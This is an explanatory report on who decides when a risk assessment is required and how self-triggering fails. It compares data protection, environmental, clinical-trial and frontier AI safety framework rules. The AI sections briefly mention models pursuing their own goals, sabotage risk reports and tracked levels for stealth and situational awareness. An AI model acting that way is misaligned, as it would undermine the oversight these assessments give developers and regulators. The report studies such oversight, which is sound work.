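# Who decides when a risk assessment is triggered, and how self-triggering fails

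## What triggers a risk assessment and who decides

A risk assessment is a structured study of the harm an activity might do, usually done before the activity begins. Road builders, drug makers, database operators and AI developers all produce them, often because the law requires it. Lawmakers seldom require a full assessment of every project, because most projects are harmless and assessments take time and money. Instead, they require one only when a project meets a certain condition, and someone has to decide whether it does.

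A trigger is the condition that requires a risk assessment, and the threshold judgment is the decision about whether a case meets that condition. This judgment comes before the assessment, so a mistake can prevent the assessment from starting, and then even the best method protects nobody. Under self-triggering, the developer (whoever proposes the activity) makes the threshold judgment about its own project. Under an external trigger, someone else makes it, or a fixed rule leaves the developer no discretion.

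Four fields have worked out rules of this kind.

- **Data protection.** EU law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to be high-risk. The organisation in charge of the processing, which the law calls the controller, carries out the DPIA and normally also judges whether it has to.
- **Environmental protection.** An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely environmental effects, made before the authorities approve the project. Some kinds of project always need one, and officials or developers sort the rest case by case.
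- **Clinical trials.** In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people generally has to file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people, must also approve the trial.
- **Frontier AI.** Several developers of the most capable AI models have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on testing those models for severe risks and on what follows from the results. Many of these frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards.

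Environmental practitioners call the preliminary check "screening". The *EIA Training Resource Manual* (2002), a handbook for people who teach environmental impact assessment (EIA), treats screening as a separate stage with four possible outcomes: no further study, a limited study, a full EIA, or more investigation to decide which of these the project needs. Screening uses basic information and takes an hour or less for most proposals. Most proposals leave the EIA process at this stage.

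### The forms a trigger can take

The loosest trigger is an open standard, a phrase that describes a level of risk and leaves the rest to judgment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), acknowledges in *When do we need to do a DPIA* that the British version of the law does not define that phrase. An open standard covers activities that nobody foresaw when the law was new, but two honest readers can disagree about whether a project meets it.

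Some rules instead list the activities that need an assessment. Under the EU's EIA directive, *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), every project in Annex I, such as a long-distance railway, needs one. For Annex II projects, each member state chooses between examining each case and setting its own thresholds or criteria. Lists can also exempt projects. *Directive Implementation*, an older survey of the member states, found that many used a "traffic light" system, with a red threshold above which a project always needs an EIA and a green one below which it never does. Projects between the two thresholds are screened individually.

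Some lists require a DPIA when a case meets a combination of criteria. The ICO gives the example of a sales firm that tracks the location of its company cars, which employees also drive in their free time. Tracking is on the regulator's list, and employees count as vulnerable because they cannot easily refuse their employer. The firm must therefore do a DPIA, without anyone having to estimate how likely harm is. Whether a DPIA is required also depends on who draws up the list. *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act* compared the DPIA requirements of 30 European countries and found gaps and differences in how they cover AI, so the same system may need a DPIA in one country but not in another.

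Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) lists the units that European states may use: megawatts for power stations, tonnes a day for landfills, floor space for shopping centres and kilometres for roads. In AI, the usual measure is the computing power used to train a model. A developer can check in minutes whether a project exceeds a threshold, but can also design the project to stay below it. The *EIA Training Resource Manual* describes a major road built in 19 km sections where the threshold is 20 km. Size is also an imperfect measure of risk. According to the manual, a quarry of less than 100 hectares would not normally merit a full EIA, but it may if it lies beside a valued ecosystem or is one of a series of quarries.

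AI developers are also debating which number to use. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it would not reflect any dangerous abilities they gained during that stage.

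An event trigger takes effect when a specified event occurs. In a drug trial, a serious and unexpected reaction in a patient obliges the company to report to the FDA. The event can also be a company's own action. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its frontier safety framework, the company publishes an extra risk analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Deployment is a matter of fact, but "significantly more capable" is an open standard, and the company decides whether a model meets it.

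The last form of trigger is a date. Anthropic also commits itself to a general risk report every three to six months, regardless of what it has released. A date requires no judgment about risk, and anyone can see when it has been missed. Anthropic (2026) records in a log of changes to the policy that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month interval had ended. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be true, but the change also shows how little a fixed rule binds a company that can rewrite it. Other frameworks set no interval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether testing frequency is tied to growth in computing power or to fixed periods, and notes that one developer's framework specifies neither.

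### Who may decide

Different people can control each of these triggers, but most often the developer decides. The *EIA Training Resource Manual* reports that proponents usually do the screening, though in some countries the authorities do it. Where neither the law nor the lists settle the matter, the ICO tells controllers that "ultimately, it's up to you to decide". At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Developers know their projects better than anyone, but they also pay for the assessment, which gives them a reason to conclude that they don't need one.

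An in-house adviser can temper that, depending on when the adviser is consulted and what powers the adviser has. Many organisations have a data protection officer, an employee or contractor who monitors compliance. The UK text of the GDPR article, *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, requires the controller to seek this officer's advice "when carrying out" a DPIA. Read literally, the duty begins only after the controller has made the most important decision, whether a DPIA is needed. The privacy researcher Olejnik, in *Analysis of Working Party 29 DPIA Guidelines*, a commentary on the 2017 draft of the EU regulators' guidance, notes that the officer may also suggest which operations should undergo a DPIA. That does not give the officer a veto. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power, since the role includes approving development and deployment decisions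 and judging what the policy means.

An independent committee is further removed from the people doing the work. The IRB is the standard example, although many IRBs belong to the university or hospital whose researchers they review, so they are more independent of the research team than of the institution. AI has a partial counterpart in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees Anthropic. Since April 2026, the trustees have had the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic's log. They cannot use this power to order the original assessment, but they can trigger a stricter stage of it.

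Elsewhere the regulator decides. In Ireland, according to a 2024 statement in the parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2024), the local planning authority or the national planning board determines whether a listed project needs an EIA, and a project of any type or scale may need one because of its nature, size or location. Some countries split the task. In Honduras, IISD reports, developers of projects with low or moderate impact use an online system with standard forms, but only the environment ministry can classify something as a megaproject, which always requires an EIA. Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement in the long run is probably for third parties to determine which AI developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough.

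Finally, the law can let any member of the public start the process. Western Australia's environmental statute, for example, allows any person to refer a significant proposal to the state's Environmental Protection Authority, which then decides whether an assessment is needed. A neighbour can therefore refer a quarry so that the authority makes that decision rather than the quarry's owner.

### The circularity problem

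Whoever decides may have to study a project's risks to know whether they are serious enough to study. An IISD guide reproduces seventeen screening questions from the European Commission, each worded so that a "yes" generally points towards an EIA. Some are easy to answer, such as whether the effect will extend over a large area. Others, such as whether the effect is highly probable or will be permanent, are among the questions an EIA is meant to answer. The guide also describes a tourism project that seems low-risk until one considers its demand for drinking water, its sewage and the extra air traffic.

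The ICO deals with the problem by having controllers screen for "red flags", features that point to a potential for high risk, and leaving the DPIA to establish whether the processing really is high-risk. If the controller is in doubt, the ICO recommends doing the DPIA anyway. This works as long as the flags are visible from outside and match the actual danger reasonably well. When there is no flag, the controller must again rely on its own judgment.

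Environmental practice relies more on stages. The *EIA Training Resource Manual* acknowledges that case-by-case screening requires considerable information about the environment, which developers are unlikely to have early on. It therefore treats screening decisions as provisional and recommends a "bump-up" or "bump-down" provision, under which new facts can move a project into a different category. For unclear cases, it describes an initial environmental examination, a cheaper study that draws on existing information, but someone still has to decide how far to take that study. Olejnik anticipated the same problem in data protection, where the draft guidelines would have required a "small DPIA" for virtually all processing to establish whether it needed a full one.

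The problem is most acute in AI, where the relevant danger is often an ability that only extensive testing reveals. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing two models is easier than proving that an ability is absent, and Anthropic no longer had to settle the harder question before writing a report.

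People can also agree about the risk and still disagree about the trigger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of a later Anthropic report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. One way to resolve such a disagreement is to base the trigger on a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of November 2026 in which Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A forecast can trigger an assessment in time, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a test result.

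### Missed and needless triggers

Screening relies on incomplete information, so it makes two kinds of error. A missed trigger is a case that met the condition but was not assessed. A needless trigger is a case that was assessed, or reported to the authorities, without meeting the condition. A case can meet the condition even if the assessment finds little risk. The ICO says the activities on its own list are not always high-risk, but there is a reasonable chance they may be.

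Suppose developers propose 1,000 projects, 50 of them dangerous, and the rule requires an assessment for exactly those 50. If screening sends 100 projects on to a full assessment and 30 of these are dangerous, it has missed 20 dangerous projects and sent on 70 that the rule didn't require to be assessed.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to assessment | 30 | 70 | 100 |
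| Cleared | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The screening correctly flags 30 dangerous projects and clears 880 harmless ones, so it is right about 910 of the 1,000 projects, or 91%. But it misses 20 of the 50 dangerous projects, or 40%. The 91% agreement rate is high despite these misses because harmless projects are so common. A screener who cleared every project without reading any files would be right about 950 of the 1,000, or 95%.

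A more cautious screening has an even lower agreement rate. If it sends 300 projects to assessment and catches 45 of the 50 dangerous ones, it is right about those 45 and 695 harmless projects, or 740 in all. Its agreement rate falls to 74%, even though the share of dangerous projects it misses also falls, from 40% to 10%. Catching 15 more dangerous projects requires 185 more needless assessments, about 12 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm from a missed project compares with the burden of an assessment, and on who bears each.

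Needless triggers are also easier to find than missed ones. The 70 needless triggers in the first screening produced 70 reports, and the developers can complain about the expense. The 20 dangerous projects it missed are among 900 cleared files. An auditor who reopened 45 of those files at random would expect to find one dangerous project, and would have to assess all 45 properly to recognise it.

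## The rules in data protection, environmental and clinical trial law

Some laws require officials to publish their reasons whenever they excuse a project from assessment, while others let a developer decide in private and keep no record. This difference matters almost as much as who decides whether an assessment is needed, because auditors can't reopen a decision without a record of it, and nobody can overrule a decision they don't know about.

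### Data protection

Under the GDPR, the controller must decide before processing starts whether a risk assessment is required. Article 35(1) requires the controller to consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and in particular any use of new technologies.

Article 35(3) of the GDPR lists three cases in which the controller must carry out an assessment. The IDPC's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, a guidance page from Malta's data protection authority, restates them. The first is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The second is large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records, and the third is large-scale monitoring of publicly accessible areas. The controller must still use some judgment because the GDPR does not define "large scale", although under its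 preamble a single doctor's patient records should not count.

National authorities narrow the question further. Article 35(4) obliges each of them to publish a list of processing that needs a DPIA, and Article 35(5) allows them to list processing that does not. Many authorities built their lists on WP248, a guideline that EU regulators adopted in 2017 and that practitioners still call by its document number. It contains nine criteria:

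1. evaluation or scoring of people, including profiling
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. systematic monitoring
4. sensitive or highly personal data
5. processing on a large scale
6. matching or combining datasets
7. data about vulnerable people
8. innovative use of technology, or new ways of organising the work
9. processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

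Processing that meets two or more criteria will usually need a DPIA. The guideline's example of processing that probably doesn't need one is an online magazine emailing the same daily digest to all its subscribers, which meets only the criterion of scale. But one criterion is sometimes enough, and a controller whose processing meets two may still conclude that the risk is not high. In that case, under the guideline, the controller should record its reasons and the views of its data protection officer. The guideline has no matching provision for a controller that counts only one criterion, although the GDPR's general principle of accountability requires every controller to be able to show that it complies. So a controller that undercounts may leave no specific record of the undercount.

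Malta's list shows how an authority can make the criteria more definite. One entry covers any use of innovative technology to process sensitive data about vulnerable people, which leaves little room for dispute. Another applies on a single criterion, the processing of personal data about vulnerable people, and it names children, employees and recipients of social assistance. Read literally, that entry would require every Maltese employer with a payroll to carry out a DPIA. The authority presumably doesn't expect that, in which case employers still have to judge for themselves what the list means.

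The IDPC tells controllers that its commissioner does not authorise DPIAs, and that they need to consult the authority only if risks would remain after reasonable safeguards. Under this "prior consultation" in Article 36, the authority has up to eight weeks to reply in writing, which it can extend by six, and it can ban the processing. But a controller consults the authority only if it has decided to do a DPIA and concluded that its own safeguards are not enough. If it never starts a DPIA, the authority may still learn of the processing from a complaint, a data breach or an inspection, and can then fine the controller up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

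National authorities may soon lose the power to write the lists. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that includes EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA. Under its proposal, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, would draft the lists, and the Commission would revise them as necessary and adopt them. The member states' governments want the regulators to make the final decision. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, removes the Commission's role and has the Board publish the lists itself. The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps that change, gives the Board nine months from the date the new law applies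 to publish the lists, and requires a review at least every three years. National lists would stay valid until the Board publishes its own.

Common lists would end the differences between countries, but not self-triggering. The June draft would not change Article 35(1), so a controller whose processing appears on neither list would still decide for itself whether it needs a DPIA. A finding of low risk could also reduce its duty to inform people, because the same draft would let a controller leave out parts of its privacy notice if, among other conditions, its processing is not likely to be high-risk in the sense of Article 35.

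The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) in February. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a news release about the opinion, they called the proposed common lists and templates "positive" and objected most strongly to a narrower definition of personal data. That definition would also affect DPIAs, because an organisation whose data no longer counted as personal would not have to decide whether a DPIA is required.

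The governments took the regulators' side on that point. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that it had agreed its position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), which keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, which may take a while. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and online privacy rules, which the privacy campaign group noyb analyses in *Ranking*. Negotiations in Parliament paused in December after a dispute inside its largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, Article 35 and the national lists remain the law.

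### Environmental assessment

EU environmental law takes most of this discretion away from the developer. Under the EIA directive, Annex I projects go to assessment without screening, and a public authority screens the Annex II projects that require individual examination. The developer describes the project, its location and its likely significant effects, and may also describe features meant to avoid harm. The authority then applies the Annex III criteria, which cover the project's characteristics, the sensitivity of its surroundings and the kind of impact it may have. It normally has 90 days to decide after receiving all the required information.

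The authority must also publish its decision and give its main reasons, whether or not it requires an EIA. A resident who disagrees with a decision not to require one can read the reasons and, subject to national rules on who may sue, challenge the decision in court. The GDPR has no equivalent for a controller's decision not to do a DPIA.

The developer still has some influence over the outcome because it writes the file that the authority reads, and an authority with few ecologists may not notice what the file leaves out. Where a member state relies on thresholds, officials may never see a project that falls below them, although the EU's Court of Justice has ruled against thresholds that consider size alone.

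Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the federal agency that would build, fund or license a project decides what assessment it needs. A private project that needs no federal money or permission normally falls outside the Act. The agency can create a categorical exclusion for a type of action that normally has no significant effect, and such actions need no further study unless unusual circumstances apply. If an action has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, the American name for a full EIA. If the effect is not significant, or the agency doesn't know whether it is, the agency prepares a shorter environmental assessment, which ends in either a published finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare the full statement.

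Congress wrote these tiers into the Act in 2023, along with a practical answer to the circularity problem. When an agency chooses a tier, it may use any reliable data and need not commission new research unless that research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are reasonable. Otherwise, the agency can decide using the information it already has, even if that information is limited.

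The changes of 2025 and 2026 kept the tiers but removed the common rules for applying them. Since 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had issued regulations for all agencies, including guidance on what makes an effect "significant". It withdrew them in April 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in a final rule in January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures, so two agencies might judge similar projects by different standards. Several agencies have also moved much of their procedures from regulations into handbooks, which they can revise more easily.

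Courts have also become less likely to intervene. In May 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases. The dispute concerned the contents of an impact statement that the agency had already written, but lower courts will probably apply the same deference to decisions not to write one. In July 2025 Congress let developers pay a fee of 125% of the expected cost of a review in return for shorter deadlines of 180 days for an environmental assessment and a year for a full statement. Developers may also draft these documents under the agency's supervision, but neither option lets them choose the tier.

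Australia's Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act) requires approval for actions likely to have a significant impact on protected matters, such as threatened species, World Heritage properties and internationally important wetlands. The 1999 Act put the duty to refer an action on a person who "thinks" that it may need approval, so the trigger depended on the developer's own belief. No federal official screens every project. Projects still enter the process by referral, and the authority decides whether a project needs a formal assessment only after it has been referred.

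*Agriculture and the EPBC Act* (2026), a guide for farmers from the National EPA, which now administers the Act, shows how many judgments come before a referral. A farmer who wants to clear some trees first decides whether the clearing is exempt as a continuation of a lawful use that started before 16 July 2000 and has not stopped, expanded or intensified since. According to the guide, changing from grazing to rotational cropping is generally an intensification, but raising the productivity of the existing grazing is generally not.

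If the exemption doesn't apply, the farmer looks up the activity in a table of green, yellow and red risks. Green covers routine work on land that is already clear, and the farmer can normally go ahead after considering whether the work might harm native species or waterways. The guide advises a more detailed self-assessment for yellow activities and asking the agency for help with a referral for red ones. A farmer who concludes that a significant impact is unlikely can proceed without telling the agency.

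Under the guide, farmers should document their reasoning for medium- and high-risk actions and keep the evidence. Its template has space for ecological surveys, but farmers don't have to commission any at this stage, so a farmer may find no sign of a threatened species because nobody has looked for one. Exempt actions need no self-assessment at all, so a farmer who misreads the exemption may have no file for anyone to check.

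The reforms of 2025 kept this structure and narrowed the exemption. It no longer covers land that has gone uncleared for 15 years or more, or clearing within 50 metres of a watercourse, wetland or drainage line in the Great Barrier Reef catchments. These limits are sensible for a rule that farmers apply to themselves, because an official can check both from maps and old satellite images. "Intensification" is much harder to check. A farmer who loses the exemption still doesn't automatically go to the agency, because the farmer also decides whether the clearing would have a significant impact.

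The government can ask for a referral that a developer hasn't made, and anyone who causes a significant impact without approval risks a penalty. The National EPA recommends referral "for legal certainty" where a significant impact is likely. Legal certainty benefits a cautious developer, but it matters less to one who expects nobody to check.

### Clinical research

Under American drug law, the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for a trial) makes the first decision about whether the trial needs an investigational new drug application (IND). What counts as a drug depends on the purpose of the study as well as the substance. A vitamin sold as a food supplement can become an investigational drug when researchers test whether it treats depression, and researchers used to thinking of it as food can easily miss that.

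The main exemption covers drugs already lawfully on the American market. A sponsor needs no IND if it satisfies all of these conditions:

- It does not intend to use the study to support a new use or another significant change in the drug's labelling.
- It does not intend to use the study to support a significant change in the advertising of a prescription drug.
- The dose, the route into the body, the choice of patients and other factors do not significantly increase the risks.
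- It follows the rules on IRB review and informed consent.
- It does not promote the drug as safe or effective for the use under study.

Most of these conditions concern facts or the sponsor's own intentions. The condition on risk is the open standard, and it matters most for patients. A cancer specialist who wants to try a higher dose of an approved drug has to decide whether the increase in risk is "significant". The specialist can ask the FDA, but can't file an IND to be safe, because the FDA doesn't accept applications for trials that meet this exemption. The regulation also doesn't require a sponsor to tell the FDA that it has relied on the exemption. The IRB still reviews the trial and may question the sponsor's reasoning.

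Once a sponsor files an IND, it must wait 30 days from the day the FDA receives the application before starting the trial, unless the agency lets it start sooner. During that time the FDA can impose a clinical hold, an order that stops the trial from starting. If the FDA does nothing, the trial may begin once the IRB has approved it. The sponsor therefore decides whether the FDA gets those 30 days, because the sponsor first judges whether the trial needs an IND.

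Research without drugs or devices comes under the Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by many US federal agencies. It applies mainly to studies those agencies conduct or fund, and exempts several categories of low-risk research from ordinary IRB review, including many surveys, interviews and studies of existing records. The regulations do not specify who decides whether a study fits one of these categories.

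The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), confirms that the regulations allow investigators to exempt their own studies. It recommends against letting them do so independently because of a potential conflict of interest. OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination*, in a copy from 2012, already calls this advice "long-standing". Institutions may ignore it as long as their exemption decisions are accurate.

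OHRP also describes a compromise in which an institution could give investigators a checklist of easy yes-or-no questions whose answers lead to a clear conclusion. The investigator would file the completed checklist with an office at the institution and could start work at once. This is still self-triggering, but the institution would know about every exemption and could audit them later. The checklist also replaces a general question about risk with specific questions about the study. In 2015 federal agencies proposed an official online tool along these lines but left it out of the final revision of the Common Rule.

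The office recommends that the record include the exemption category so that an auditor can check it. HHS keeps the final authority to decide whether a study it conducts or funds is exempt, but it can use that authority only if it learns of the study, and investigators don't have to report exemptions to it.

For medical devices, more parties take part in the judgment. The sponsor first decides whether the device poses a significant risk in the planned study. It does if it has the potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare and is, for example, an implant, a life-support machine or an important means of diagnosis. The test concerns the planned use, so the same device can pose a significant risk in one study but not in another.

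A sponsor who considers the risk significant must apply to the FDA for an investigational device exemption, which permits the study to run. A sponsor who considers it not significant explains why to the IRB. If the IRB disagrees, the sponsor must tell the FDA within five working days and cannot start the study without the agency's approval. The FDA can overrule both the sponsor and the IRB.

This arrangement addresses the sponsor's conflict of interest, since no sponsor can settle the question alone. But if the sponsor and the IRB agree that the risk is not significant, the study can begin under lighter rules without any notice to the FDA. The FDA does receive a report when the IRB disagrees with the sponsor and finds the risk significant, so the agency can correct an IRB that is too cautious more easily than one that is too trusting.

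### A voice app that detects depression

Suppose a hospital wants to test a phone app that analyses a one-minute voice recording and scores the speaker for depression, and is considering three designs. In an archive study, researchers run the app on old recordings of consultations. In a hidden-score study, 300 patients record themselves every week and a psychiatrist interviews all of them, but the people treating them don't see the app's scores. In a triage study, nurses use the scores to decide who gets an interview, and patients with low scores don't get one.

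If the hospital is in Malta, it has to decide whether it needs a DPIA. The hidden-score study may well fall outside the three fixed cases in Article 35(3). It monitors no public area, it leads to no decisions about patients, and 300 people at one hospital may not count as large scale. A hospital lawyer who checked only those cases could conclude that no DPIA was necessary.

The nine criteria lead to a different answer, because the app meets four of them. It scores people, it uses health data, the patients are vulnerable and the technology is new. The hospital might also meet the criterion on combining datasets if it links the recordings to medical records, and weekly recordings might count as systematic monitoring, but it doesn't need to resolve either point. The IDPC's list removes any remaining doubt, since its entry on innovative technology covers sensitive data about vulnerable people.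 The list's entry on biometric data applies only if the app uses the voice to identify the speaker.

The hospital must therefore complete a DPIA before the first patient makes a recording. The archive study needs one too, for much the same reasons, and its patients never expected anyone to use their consultations this way. The triage study raises more serious concerns because its depression score determines who sees a psychiatrist. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, and the depression score looks similar.

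Suppose the DPIA finds that a leak of the recordings from the app maker's servers would expose patients' illnesses. If the hospital instead keeps the recordings on its own encrypted system and deletes them after analysis, it may reasonably conclude that no high risk remains. It then has no duty to consult the authority, which would be as unaware of the study as if the hospital had skipped the DPIA.

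If the same hospital were in the United States and had federal funding, it would not need an IND, because the app is not a drug. The archive study would probably qualify for the Common Rule's exemption for research on existing health records, provided that federal health privacy law already governs their use. Deleting the patients' names alone would not anonymize the recordings, because that law treats voice prints as identifiers.

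How the investigator describes the hidden-score study could determine whether an IRB reviews it fully. The study involves interviews and audio recordings of adults, so it resembles research that the Common Rule often exempts. But it also tests a product meant to diagnose an illness, which makes it a device study, and the FDA's own rules on IRB review contain no exemption for interviews. A checklist that only covers interviews would lead the investigator to conclude wrongly that the study is exempt, which is a good reason to have someone else write the questions.

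The device rules also treat the designs differently. The FDA exempts some diagnostic devices from most of its rules on device studies if the test is non-invasive, puts no energy into the body and does not replace an established method of diagnosis. The hidden-score study appears to qualify because a psychiatrist interviews every patient whatever the app finds, but it still needs IRB review.

The triage study cannot use that exemption, because patients with low scores receive no other diagnosis. The hospital, as sponsor, has to judge the risk. It might argue that an app that only listens can't seriously hurt anyone. The IRB, which may belong to the same hospital, might answer that a severely depressed patient with a falsely low score could go without care and attempt suicide. If the IRB finds a significant risk, the hospital has to report this to the FDA and get its approval. If the IRB accepts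 the hospital's argument, the study starts and the FDA may never hear of it.

The software is identical in all three designs, but the answer changes depending on whether anyone acts on the score. The hospital knows this long before it has any evidence of the app's accuracy, so a trigger based on the planned use can work earlier than one based on measured harm.

### The rules compared

Of these eight rules, only three keep the first decision away from the developer altogether, and all three are environmental.

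| Rule | Who decides first | Test | Timing | Record of a decision not to assess | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Controller | Likely high risk, three fixed cases and national lists | Before processing | Written reasons if two or more WP248 criteria apply | Data protection authority, if it learns of the processing |
| EU EIA directive, Annex I | The law itself | Type and size of project | Before consent | Not applicable, apart from rare exemptions | Courts |
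| EU EIA directive, Annex II | Public authority, or national thresholds | Annex III criteria | Usually within 90 days of full information | Published decision with reasons after individual screening | Courts |
| NEPA | Federal agency | Reasonably foreseeable significant effect | Before the agency acts | Published finding after an environmental assessment; often little for a categorical exclusion | Courts, with substantial deference to the agency |
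| EPBC Act | Developer | Likely significant impact on a protected matter | Before the action | Developer's own self-assessment; none for exempt actions | Environment agency or courts, if the case reaches them |
| IND | Sponsor | Any drug trial, unless an exemption applies | Before the trial, with a 30-day wait after filing | No notice to the FDA | FDA |
| Common Rule exemptions | Whoever the institution chooses | Categories of exempt research | Before the research | Exemption category in the institution's files, as OHRP recommends | HHS, for research it conducts or funds |
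| Device risk | Sponsor, then IRB | Potential for serious risk in the planned use | Before the study | IRB's files; no notice to the FDA if sponsor and IRB agree | IRB over the sponsor, FDA over both |

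## The rules in AI developers' frameworks and AI law

AI developers wrote triggers for themselves before any legislature did. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google now has a framework too. An AI company with a safety framework both chooses and applies the condition that triggers an assessment, and can change it later, whereas a controller under the GDPR applies a condition that lawmakers chose. The newest laws mostly leave AI companies with this control.

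### The thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High significantly increases the risk of severe harm by a known route, while one that reaches Critical opens a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, for example, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical one could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one.

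OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. Both conditions describe what a model can do in the world, so no single test score can show whether a model meets them. OpenAI also doesn't say how many systems count as "many", or how original a strategy must be to count as "novel".

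Two companies can set different thresholds for the same danger. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical ability in AI research is whether a model has, for several months, cut the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Anthropic considers its threshold met if progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause, or if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A threefold speed-up could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold is not met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

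Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on Critical Capability Levels. Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds meant to capture significant but less than severe risks. So far they cover weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). One concerns a model's ability to act stealthily and understand its own situation.

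### What starts an evaluation

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements these policies share, but the three companies have chosen quite different triggers.

The main trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is release. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that the company's existing safeguards don't already address. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release counts, so nobody has to estimate a risk to decide whether those models are covered. Other cases need more judgment. An AI agent that only OpenAI's staff will use is covered if it is a substantial advance on earlier systems. A small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, is covered if its abilities have grown unexpectedly, which the company is unlikely to notice without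 testing it first. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides.

Google uses two stages, much as environmental authorities do. It carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as giving a few trusted testers access. Later versions first go through a less demanding check. After a round of post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems, staff compare the new version's size, origins and general benchmark scores with those of the last version that had a full assessment. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

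This saves a lot of work on minor updates, but it relies on general benchmarks to reveal specific dangers. A version that had become much better at planning a cyberattack and only slightly better at everything else might pass the first check. Google says it may run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests at this stage, but it doesn't promise to.

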